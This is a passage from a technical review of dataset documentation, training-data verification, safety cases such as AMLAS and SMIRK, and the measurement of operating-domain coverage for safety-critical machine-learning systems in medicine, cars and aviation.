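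Some risks appear only when a reader combines the entries. The hospital changed scanners in 2019, and the pandemic probably made pneumonia more common in 2020. A model could therefore learn to associate the look of scanner B's images with pneumonia. To check for this, a developer would need the rate of pneumonia for each scanner, much as Compton and colleagues needed the rate of each disease at each hospital.

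The inclusion rule warns of a shift without giving its size. Suppose that the dataset has 4,000 patients and that 1,200 of them (30%) have pneumonia. If the record also stated that 40,000 adults had X-rays in this period, and that 60% of those with pneumonia had a CT scan, a developer could work out that

1,200 / 0.6 = 2,000

of the 40,000 had pneumonia, or 5%. The inclusion rate for people without pneumonia would be 2,800 out of 38,000, or about 7%. With both rates, the developer could reweight the data to match the hospital's patients. This would still assume that pneumonia looks the same in patients who did and did not have a CT scan, which may be false if doctors order CT scans mainly for unclear cases.

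Alderman and colleagues recommend that dataset makers describe how and why they sampled the data, and how this may have affected the dataset's composition. They do not explicitly ask for the number of cases left out, although users who know that sampling caused a shift need that number to correct it.

### How many datasets have such records

Completed documents are rare compared with the attention the formats receive. Heinke and colleagues searched research papers and the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024 and found 260 documents describing 254 datasets. They counted 176 Datasheets, 55 Data Cards, 24 Nutrition Labels, two Healthsheets and no Accountability Documentation, which add up to 257 rather than 260. Only 18 of the documents described health datasets. Of the 1,332 works they analysed that cite the Datasheet paper, 64 contained or mentioned a completed Datasheet.

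The true number is certainly higher, because the search could not cover companies' internal documents and left out the simpler dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Two older audits cover those cards. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found that 28% of the site's 6,758 datasets had any documentation in July 2022. In a random sample of 321 cards, 41% gave the licence, which contains no information about distribution shift, while 18% described who produced the source data and 12% described who labelled it. If the sample is representative, only about 5% of all the datasets had an entry on who produced the data.

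Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* that the site had 24,065 datasets by March 2023. Only 31% were documented, but these accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% of the cards had content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. But the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards. The audit also counted a section as complete if it had any content, however uninformative. Both audits are now out of date, since the number of datasets on the site was doubling every 18 weeks at the time.

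One likely reason for the gaps is the work that documentation takes. Heinke and colleagues report that a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset took more than two months and involved over 15 people. They also surveyed 29 people who make or use health datasets. Users rated the formats useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations, but the group was small, and people who already cared about documentation may have been more likely to respond.

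### What medical device summaries disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence for medical devices it authorises, including those that use AI. A hospital could use a summary to judge whether a device has worked for patients like its own, but the summaries often lack the necessary details. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023. The summaries omitted the number of study sites for 81.6% of the devices and the participants' demographics for 95.5%. The median number of sites, where available, was four.

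*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) examined 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 55.9% of the devices and stated that no such study had been done for another 24.1%. Only 28.7% of the reported studies had information on each sex, and 23.2% had information on age groups. Without information on age groups, a hospital with unusually old patients cannot tell whether a device's overall accuracy applies to them.

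Disclosure may be improving. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that among 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% of summaries gave participants' sex and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. They compare the race or ethnicity figure with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices from 1995 to 2023. Different teams produced the two figures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

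These reviews mainly concern the people on whom companies tested the devices, so they are only indirect evidence about training data records. A company may also have better records than the public summary shows, and may have given some of them to the regulator. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device may have only the summary.

### Public summaries for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, face separate disclosure rules in California and the European Union. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules. California's AB 2013, a law on generative AI, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources and size, how and when the developer collected them, how it cleaned them, any use of synthetic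 data, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The template has sections for public datasets, licensed data, web pages, users' data and synthetic data. It also has fields for the latest date of collection and a list of the web domains that supplied the most content.

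Dates are probably the most useful entries for predicting shift, because language models tend to do worse on text newer than their pretraining data. Records of synthetic data would also help if they included the generating model's exact version and system prompt.

A list of sources is less informative. A high-level summary could accurately describe both ImageNet and LAION as web images without including how much they differ in their shares of sketches and other renditions. Entries on copyright and personal information serve other purposes and, like the licence in the hospital example, contain almost no information about shift.

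### Checking whether a record is true

An outsider who can only query a finished model has little chance of checking its training summary. Shen and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised a text without reproducing it, and that the same text may appear in several sources. Statistical tests can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training data, but the outsider must already suspect that it was.

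A false record can mislead people about a model's robustness in two ways. A developer might falsely claim to have trained on images from rural hospitals, or hide that the training data included images from the hospital used for testing. Detecting either reliably requires the developer's cooperation.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed tests for an auditor who receives the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole training run would be too expensive. Their main test instead uses the fact that a model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

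M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If many examples show no such jump, the developer probably left them out.

A dishonest developer might also try to construct a different dataset that would have produced the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the order of the examples depend on a hash, a short code calculated from the whole dataset. Changing even one example changes the order, which would then no longer match the checkpoints.

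In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the tests could distinguish honest training from training that had skipped as little as 5% of a segment of the data. They used about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because the auditor cannot test examples that the developer has hidden. A large addition causes an unusually big change between two checkpoints, and the auditor can confirm it by repeating that part of the training. A modest addition to a few parts of the training can go undetected. The method is therefore better at exposing a false claim about rural hospitals than at detecting a small number of hidden images from the test hospital.

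The experiments covered only language models, and Choi and colleagues say the test may need changes for image models, which often see the same examples many times. The test also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist before training begins. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes another way to cheat checks that repeat parts of the training. The developer could submit code that overwrites the model's weights with values hidden in the "data".

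Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tackle undeclared additions by keeping a log during training. For each update to the model, their system signs an entry with fingerprints of the data and of the model's weights before and after. It also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared data really produce the recorded change. If the system checks each update independently with probability p, and every check of a false update exposes it, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is

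1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Liu and Sharma checked 1% of updates. At that rate, the chance of checking at least one false update is 99% if there are 500 of them, 63% if there are 100, and about 10% if there are ten. In their experiments, which spread the undeclared data evenly over the training run, the system almost always detected amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. It did so much better than Choi and colleagues' method. The probabilities suggest that undeclared data concentrated in a few updates would be harder to catch.

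Keeping the log lengthened training by at most 19% for models with up to 2 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a protected program running on the developer's own computers.

Hospitals and companies often cannot show their data to an auditor. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could help. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses them to prove that a model was trained on a specific authenticated dataset, without disclosing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a method in which the developer first commits to a dataset and auditors can then request the result of a calculation on it. An auditor could in principle obtain the rate of pneumonia for each scanner without seeing an X-ray. However, Liu and Sharma consider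 proofs of the whole training process too slow for most practical uses. They cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.

Signed records are a less resource-intensive option. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed and versioned descriptions of datasets, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) ties details such as dataset versions and sampling policies to a specific model file. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the statement was true.

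Even a perfect log of the training files would not show that their description is correct. If the fictional hospital had recorded the wrong inclusion rule, the files and their hashes would be the same. An auditor would have to compare the record with outside evidence, such as the hospital's list of everyone who had an X-ray. The scanner and dates are easier to check because medical image files usually store them. A developer who downloads a public, anonymised copy may have neither the list nor the stored details, and would then have to trust whoever wrote the record.

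## The case for using data records in a safety argument

Most safety engineers who ask for a dataset's records think the records support one step of a safety case, and that the other steps rest on tests of the model and on monitoring once the system is in use. They accept that even a complete and accurate record does not measure how a model trained on the dataset behaves.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give a detailed version of this position in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

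### From safety requirements to data requirements

AMLAS begins with the hazards of the whole system. If a car might hit a pedestrian it failed to detect, engineers turn that hazard into measurable requirements, such as identifying any person in a defined area with at least 93% accuracy. They decide what the data must be like only after setting these requirements. Hawkins and colleagues ask for four kinds of data requirement.

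*Relevance* is how closely the data match the intended operating conditions. A diagnostic tool for British hospitals, for example, might need X-rays from the types of machine those hospitals use. *Completeness* is how much of the range of those conditions the data cover. Data for a self-driving car might need to include every time of day and kind of lighting in which it will drive.

*Accuracy* covers errors in measurement and labelling. If a model has to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, the labelling rules must specify which part of the body counts as a person's position. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. *Balance* is how the examples are distributed among classes and other features. Their example is the kidney-injury model trained mostly on men's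 records, which needed an explicit requirement for balance between the sexes.

Developers must then justify the requirements in a separate report, because a dataset can meet a specification that leaves out something important. The justification usually involves expert review and statistical analysis.

Developers train the model on one set of data and test it on a separate set. An independent team uses a third set, the verification data, to look for realistic ways the model might fail. The developers never see the verification data, because they might otherwise fix the particular failures it exposes without fixing the general weakness.

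A *data generation log* records the decisions behind all three sets and the reasons for them. For example, if engineers filmed from an experimental car, they should explain in the log why its differences from the final car do not matter. If they estimated missing blood pressure readings from patients' ages, they should explain why that was reasonable. A datasheet may contain much of the same information, but in the log engineers have to relate it to requirements for a particular use.

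Validation then checks the datasets against the requirements, and developers must justify any shortfall. If a British system is built on American hospital data, they must describe how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries and what effect these differences have.

The resulting argument has one main claim, that the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model. Two narrower claims support it:

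- The data requirements are good enough to make it possible to develop a model that meets the safety requirements.
- The datasets meet the data requirements.

The first claim is only that a safe model is possible. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee one, so evidence about the actual model has to come from the later stages.

A safety case for Phoenix would have had to require data relevant to American roads, and the KITTI data would have failed that requirement before anyone ran the Karlsruhe car detector there. The engineers would not have had to foresee that car size would cause the trouble. This partly answers sceptics who point out that perfect documentation would not have improved the detector's score in America.

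### A worked example: SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake for things that are not people. If the object passes both checks and a set of simple rules, the car brakes.

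The operational design domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues derived data requirements from these conditions and the safety requirements, then wrote scripts to generate the images.

| Operating condition or safety requirement | Data requirement | What the scripts produced |
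|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians stand still or move at less than 15 km/h | Paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h | Speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second |
| The model finds pedestrians within 80 m | Distances from 10 to 100 m | Starting distances from 10 to 100 m, in steps of 10 m |
| The model locates pedestrians to within 50 cm | Label boxes that contain the whole person and are at most 10% too large | Labels calculated from the simulator's own record of each pedestrian's position |
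| Men, women, boys and road workers may appear | Images of all these types | Eight figures: three women, three men, a male construction worker and a boy |

Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios, which varied its speed, direction and distance from the car. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the data requirements line by line, and the finished images went through automated checks. Borg and colleagues also compared the mix of pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics. They aimed to roughly match the mix among people killed, but raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% to reduce the risk of bias.

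The log is detailed enough for a reader to find two gaps. The first is in the top row of the table, where the requirement includes people standing still, but the slowest figure in the scripts moves at one metre per second. Borg and colleagues still counted this requirement as fulfilled because the label boxes varied in shape, which suggested varied arm and leg movements.

The second gap is in how they divided the data. They put each figure in only one of the three sets, so that the model would be tested on figures absent from its training data. The boy makes up 12.5% of the pedestrians overall, but all of his images are in the verification data, so the model trained on two men, one woman and no children. AMLAS expects each set to meet the data requirements, and on that reading the training data did not meet them.

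Only tests could show whether these gaps affected SMIRK's behaviour. Within 80 m, the system detected the boy in 99.4% of images, so the lack of children in training did little harm at that range. In full simulations of the braking system, SMIRK braked in time in all three scenarios with a stationary pedestrian, which is weak evidence but does address the gap.

The tests also revealed a problem that the log helps to explain. On its own, the pedestrian detector raised false alarms in 0.21% of verification images, above the limit of 0.1%. Adding the anomaly detector cut this to 0.015%, but within 50 m it also increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. That was 3.2% of the images at that range, still under the 7% limit.

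Borg and colleagues break the results down into men, women and children. Men account for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92%. According to the log, the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. These misses are more likely to have occurred because he looked unlike the three people in the training data than because the anomaly detector works badly for men, as one might conclude from the test results alone. Road workers are part of the operational design domain, so the misses deserve attention even though the average met the requirement.

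In the full simulations, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 main scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 m from the car. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes that represented harmless objects.

SMIRK is an unusually easy case for data records. The scripts contain almost every decision about the data, the simulator supplies the labels, and nothing appears in an image unless someone put it there. For the same reason, the images contain little of the variety of a real road. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they expect that a safety case for a real vehicle would differ most in its evidence on data and deployment.

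### Aviation

Engineers usually show that aircraft software is safe by tracing each part of it to a written requirement. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says this may not fully work for learned models, because a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The agency's answer is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model will perform well on new inputs.

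Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, includes objectives for data management. They cover the correctness of datasets, including bias, and their completeness and representativeness. They also cover the origin of the data, the labelling process, the ability to trace data from source to use, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

As in AMLAS, data management is only one part of the evidence EASA expects. It also expects robustness tests, a link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitoring for changes in the data once the system is in service. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. For example, a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output.

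Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA says it is not definitive. Two later documents would take the approach further, but both were still proposals in September 2026. The first, NPA 2025-07, is a Notice of Proposed Amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

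The second is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to systems that operate without a person present and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning. A data record for reinforcement learning would have to describe the simulator or other environment that produces the data during training.

### Cars

Car makers already had two safety standards when learned components became common. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in an unusual pose. Borg and colleagues used ISO 21448 together with AMLAS.

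ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset much like other safety-related parts, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and an analysis of how faults in the data could lead to harm. It also calls for an assurance argument that connects this work to the safety of the AI system. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. Car makers have to follow ISO/PAS 8800 only if a law or contract requires it.

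### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers data and performance in separate articles, and both apply to the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, keep track of where the data came from, examine them for bias and identify gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, which comes close to a duty to consider distribution shift.

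Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market. Where relevant, this must include the provenance of the training data and how developers selected and labelled them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. A developer could keep excellent records under Articles 10 and 11 and still break Article 15. None of the three articles sets a numerical threshold, so developers have to argue that their data are representative enough and their model robust enough for its purpose.

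A draft European standard on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18284, is meant to turn Article 10 into more specific steps. Developers who follow it would be legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act only after the standard is finished and the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as AI that helps run water or electricity supplies, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

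The Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. Their own safety laws still govern them, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. In aviation, NPA 2025-07 is a step in that process. EASA slides about the notice list the agency's own objectives alongside the Act's duty to examine data for biases that could affect health and safety.

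### The objection that records describe a process

All these schemes face the objection that a data record describes a process, while a safety case has to establish how a model behaves. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten retinal models that had identical data records but differed in robustness.

Records may even do harm if a thick file makes people overconfident, and SMIRK gives some support to this worry. Borg and colleagues supplied all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS called for. Experienced engineers reviewed the data requirements, and the images went through automated checks. In the finished argument, Borg and colleagues still counted the requirement for stationary pedestrians as fulfilled.

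The best reply comes from work on *defeaters*, reasons that would undermine a claim. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that contradict a conclusion from those that break the link between the conclusion and its evidence. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, adapted the idea for safety cases. In their method, *eliminative argumentation*, engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and become more confident in the claim as they eliminate those reasons. They look for three kinds of defeater, which SMIRK can illustrate.

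A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim itself. If the claim is that SMIRK detects pedestrians reliably, one rebutting defeater is that it misses construction workers. Only tests or experience in use can show whether it does, so a data record cannot help eliminate this defeater.

An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the test labels may be wrong, which would make the reported accuracy wrong too. SMIRK's log largely removes this doubt because the labels came from the simulator. For a real dataset, the record would have to include who labelled the images and how often they disagreed.

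An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is accurate. SMIRK's high test scores would mean little if the test images were near-copies of the training images. The log rules out the most obvious form of this problem because no figure appears in more than one set, so the scores are evidence of how SMIRK handles new people. A separate company also ran the verification. However, the roads and weather were nearly the same in all three sets, so the scores aren't evidence of how SMIRK would perform in new places.

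On this account, data records are mainly useful for interpreting test results. For example, recorded positions exposed the overlap in the NAVSIM driving benchmark. This did not change the models' behaviour, but it removed a reason to trust them on unfamiliar streets.

Records also help with monitoring, because people can recognize a change in conditions only if they have a description of the original ones. If a hospital's record names the scanner that produced the training images, its staff will know to test the model again when they replace that scanner. SMIRK's anomaly detector automates a similar comparison for each image, but it was so unreliable at close range that Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

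Most of the objection is correct, because records cannot establish that a model behaves well. A gap in the records can be enough reason to withhold a claim until someone runs more tests, but the absence of apparent gaps is never enough reason to accept one. The sceptic is right to reject any safety case that treats records as proof of robustness, but wrong to conclude that testers don't need them.

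Eliminative argumentation can address only the doubts that engineers think of. If they report eliminating 18 of 20 doubts, the total leaves out any they missed. Before researchers discovered that networks could recognise a hospital from a few pixels of an X-ray, few engineers would have listed that as a reason to distrust a test. A detailed record at least lets others look for doubts that the original engineers missed, as the gaps in SMIRK's data show.

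The table below applies this reasoning to claims a safety case might contain, assuming somebody has checked the record against outside evidence.

| Claim | Can a data record support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The training data came from the stated places, dates and selection rule | Yes | Nothing further |
| No patient, street or simulated figure appears in both the training and the test data | Yes, if the record identifies each one | Nothing further |
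| The training data contain no examples of a particular operating condition | Yes, if the record covers that condition | Nothing further |
| The test results apply to the intended operating conditions | It can help | A comparison of the test data with those conditions |
| The data cover the whole operational design domain | It can help | A measure of coverage and a justified threshold |
| The model does not rely on recognising the data's source | It can help, by giving the outcome rate for each source | Tests in which those rates change |
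| The model keeps its accuracy under a named shift | It can help, by showing what the test scores mean | Tests of the finished model under that shift |
| This copy of the model is as robust as others trained on the same data | No | Tests of this copy |
| The model will cope with conditions that nobody has listed | No | Monitoring and a safe fallback, which reduce the risk but do not prove the claim |

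## Whether documented data can be shown to cover the operating conditions

A data record can support a claim of coverage only if someone can compare it with the operational design domain (ODD) and identify what is missing. The comparison has to include combinations of operating conditions as well as each condition separately, because conditions occur together. For example, a car's training data may include thousands of images of rain and thousands taken at night, but none of rain at night.

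### Counting combinations

Suppose that engineers describe an ODD by 20 conditions, such as weather, lighting and road type, and divide each into 5 values. The number of full combinations is

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

or about 95 trillion. A camera that recorded a thousand new combinations every second would need about 3,000 years to record them all.

Pairs are far fewer. There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 conditions, and each choice has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 190 × 25 = 4,750 pairs of values. Each example contains 190 of them at once, so a few dozen well-chosen examples could contain them all. *Pairwise coverage* is the share of possible pairs that appear in a dataset. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the general definition, for combinations of any t conditions:

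coverage = (t-way combinations in the data) / (valid t-way combinations)

The usual reason for covering only pairs of factors comes from conventional software. Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy*, describes a US government study of software failures in 15 years of medical device recall data. A single factor caused 65% of the faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. A two-factor fault might, for example, occur only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Studies of other software found no failure that involved more than six factors.

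A neural network combines all its inputs at once, so its failures may not follow the same pattern. In one of Kuhn's examples, a crash in which a car failed to brake for a lorry involved four factors: the lorry's white side, a bright sky, its height off the ground and its position across the road. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that covering all combinations of t factors cannot rule out a fault that needs more than t. With 20 conditions that each have 5 possible values, there are 142,500 three-way combinations and about 3 million four-way ones.

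Pair counts may still help to predict the effect of a distribution shift. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compares satellite images from Southern and Northern California, which a model had to sort by whether they contained an aeroplane. According to Kuhn, a co-author, a model trained on 21,151 southern images did worse in the north, but one trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse in the south. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three values each. Of the pairs of feature values in the northern images, 12% were missing from the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern ones. The missing pairs therefore fit the result better than the number of images does. But this is a single comparison, and Kuhn says the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs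 more study.

A model can fail on a combination of class and style that its training data lacks, even if the data covers each separately. Kempf and colleagues' model trained on every class and on quickdraw images of some classes, but it failed almost completely on quickdraw images of the others. Separate lists of classes and styles would not have revealed this gap. Finding such gaps requires a record of the conditions for each example, but most dataset documentation describes the collection as a whole.

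Full pairwise coverage shows only that the dataset has at least one example of every listed pair of conditions. One example may be too few to learn from, and the model may still get that pair wrong. The score also depends on how engineers wrote the list. If the list has a single value for rain, a dataset with only drizzle covers it, and a condition that nobody listed doesn't affect the score.

### A test on aircraft collision avoidance

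Some aircraft systems are easier to check than cameras because they take only a few numbers as input. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) proposes defining an aeronautical operational design domain by its data parameters rather than by the scenarios usually used for cars. This makes the operating conditions easier to count.

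EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, expects test data to cover a system's whole operational design domain (ODD), but leaves open how developers should demonstrate this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure complete coverage for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

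To apply the method, engineers merge closely related conditions, work out how the remaining ones depend on one another, and remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. They then divide each condition into ranges, called bins, which are narrower where small differences matter more to safety. Finally, they check that the data include at least one example of every remaining combination of bins, which is a much stricter requirement than pairwise coverage.

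VerticalCAS has five inputs: the difference in altitude between two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The case study merged no conditions and divided each into equal bins.

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five inputs, divided into bins | 55,296,000 |
| After fixing the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 |
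| After removing encounters considered harmless | 76,416 |
| Remaining combinations that appear in the data | 2,001 |

One rule for removing encounters comes from simple physics. A near-collision means that the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and the other aircraft flies level. With τ seconds left, a near-collision is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most

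100 + 53.3·τ feet

With ten seconds left, engineers can therefore ignore any aircraft more than 633 feet above or below.

The data's 1.97 million rows covered only 2.6% of the final combinations. Before the removals, those rows fell into 6,455 combinations, an average of about 300 rows each. The rows came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage, so the low score is unsurprising. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is more useful than the score, because engineers can turn it into new simulations.

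The removals probably discard some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues say they discard none. The removed encounters include all those in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. If two aircraft are 50 feet apart vertically and separating at 10 feet per second, they will be only 70 feet apart two seconds later, which is still a near-collision if they pass each other at that moment.

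Most of the reduction also came from fixing two inputs, so a perfect score would not cover an intruder that climbs or descends, or show whether the network responds properly to different previous advice. The method has not yet been tried on a system with many conditions. Even if engineers could remove 60% of the 95 trillion combinations in the earlier example, 38 trillion would remain.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, because an example in a bin shows only that someone tested that region, not that the model behaved correctly there.

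### Matching the proportions met in use

Coverage gives a rare combination of operating conditions the same weight as a common one. EASA also wants data to be *representative*, that is, to follow the distribution expected in use. The two aims can conflict, because a representative sample of ordinary flights would contain very few near-collisions.

In a companion paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a way to check representativeness. Developers choose a target distribution for each condition, preferably from real-world data. If there are none, they use reference simulations, then a physically reasonable assumption, then expert judgement or existing standards. They record which they used and why. They then compare the target with the dataset using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

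D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the target share of value x, and Q(x) is its share of the dataset. Suppose a car will do 70% of its driving by day, 20% at dusk and 10% at night, while the corresponding shares of the dataset are 90%, 8% and 2%. D is then about 0.17. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, 0.15 to 0.30 as a reason to collect more data, and 0.5 or more as a failure. These thresholds are their own, since EASA sets none.

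The check treats each condition separately, so it can't detect missing combinations such as rain at night. If half of all driving is in rain and half is at night, a dataset with the right share of each would score a perfect 0 even if it had no rainy nights. The result also depends on where the target came from. If the target was an expert's guess, a close match shows only that the dataset agrees with the guess.

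EASA had already commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to look for practical tools. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. No method the consortium tested could isolate even a few of them. Most were meant for other purposes, and their results were "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis. Slides from EASA (2024) also mention a "notable lack of tools" for the task.

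The consortium still found the results encouraging and dismissed few methods. It had some success with tables and images, but got no helpful results from numerical descriptions of speech. This gap is serious for one of its test cases, a system that transcribes air traffic control instructions and must handle French and Chinese accents. The consortium recommends using the operational design domain to specify the data in advance, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is missing. If this is right, developers cannot fully judge coverage until they have a model to test.

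### When part of a dataset is unreliable

Coverage measures also don't account for the quality of each example. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined data for training and testing the safety of language models in Hausa, Swahili and French. They divided the datasets by language and audited each of the 25 resulting parts separately, because figures for a whole collection can hide a weak part.

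Annotators of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hateful and derogatory passages, agreed least on the Kenyan part, where κ was 0.13 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Only about 8% of the Kenyan passages were purely in Swahili. The dataset was carefully documented, with local fact-checkers as annotators, a full data statement and an open discussion of the low score. But a developer who only counted languages would have marked Swahili as covered and missed the problem that the Kenyan figures showed.

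UbuntuGuard is a clearer case of a good overall description hiding a weak part. It presents ten African languages as comparably covered, and it set a minimum quality score of 70 for its machine-translated policy documents. It released the Swahili translations, which scored 93.30, but also the Hausa ones, which scored 66.37. The scoring method does not seem to be at fault, because Hausa conversations from the same process scored 93.31.

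Only six of the 25 parts came with a score for agreement between annotators in the relevant language. For Hausa, one dataset's paper described 986 prompts, but its makers had released only 300. Four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, so they are not four independent tests of a model. Onuoha and colleagues' ratings of each gap's seriousness are less certain than these figures because only one person rated each part.

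Showing that a dataset covers its operating conditions requires the number of examples and the reliability of the labels for each condition, not just for the whole dataset.

### What theory requires

A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separates what developers can learn from records from what they can learn only in the place of use. It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers:

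error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ

Here d measures the divergence between the distributions of training inputs and inputs in use. Two models of the type under consideration may disagree at different rates on the two sets of inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those rates for any pair of models. The term λ is the lowest sum of the errors in training and in use that any single model of that type could achieve.

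The bound follows from comparing the developer's model, h, with the model that achieves λ, h*. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in use than in training, and in training they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the bound.

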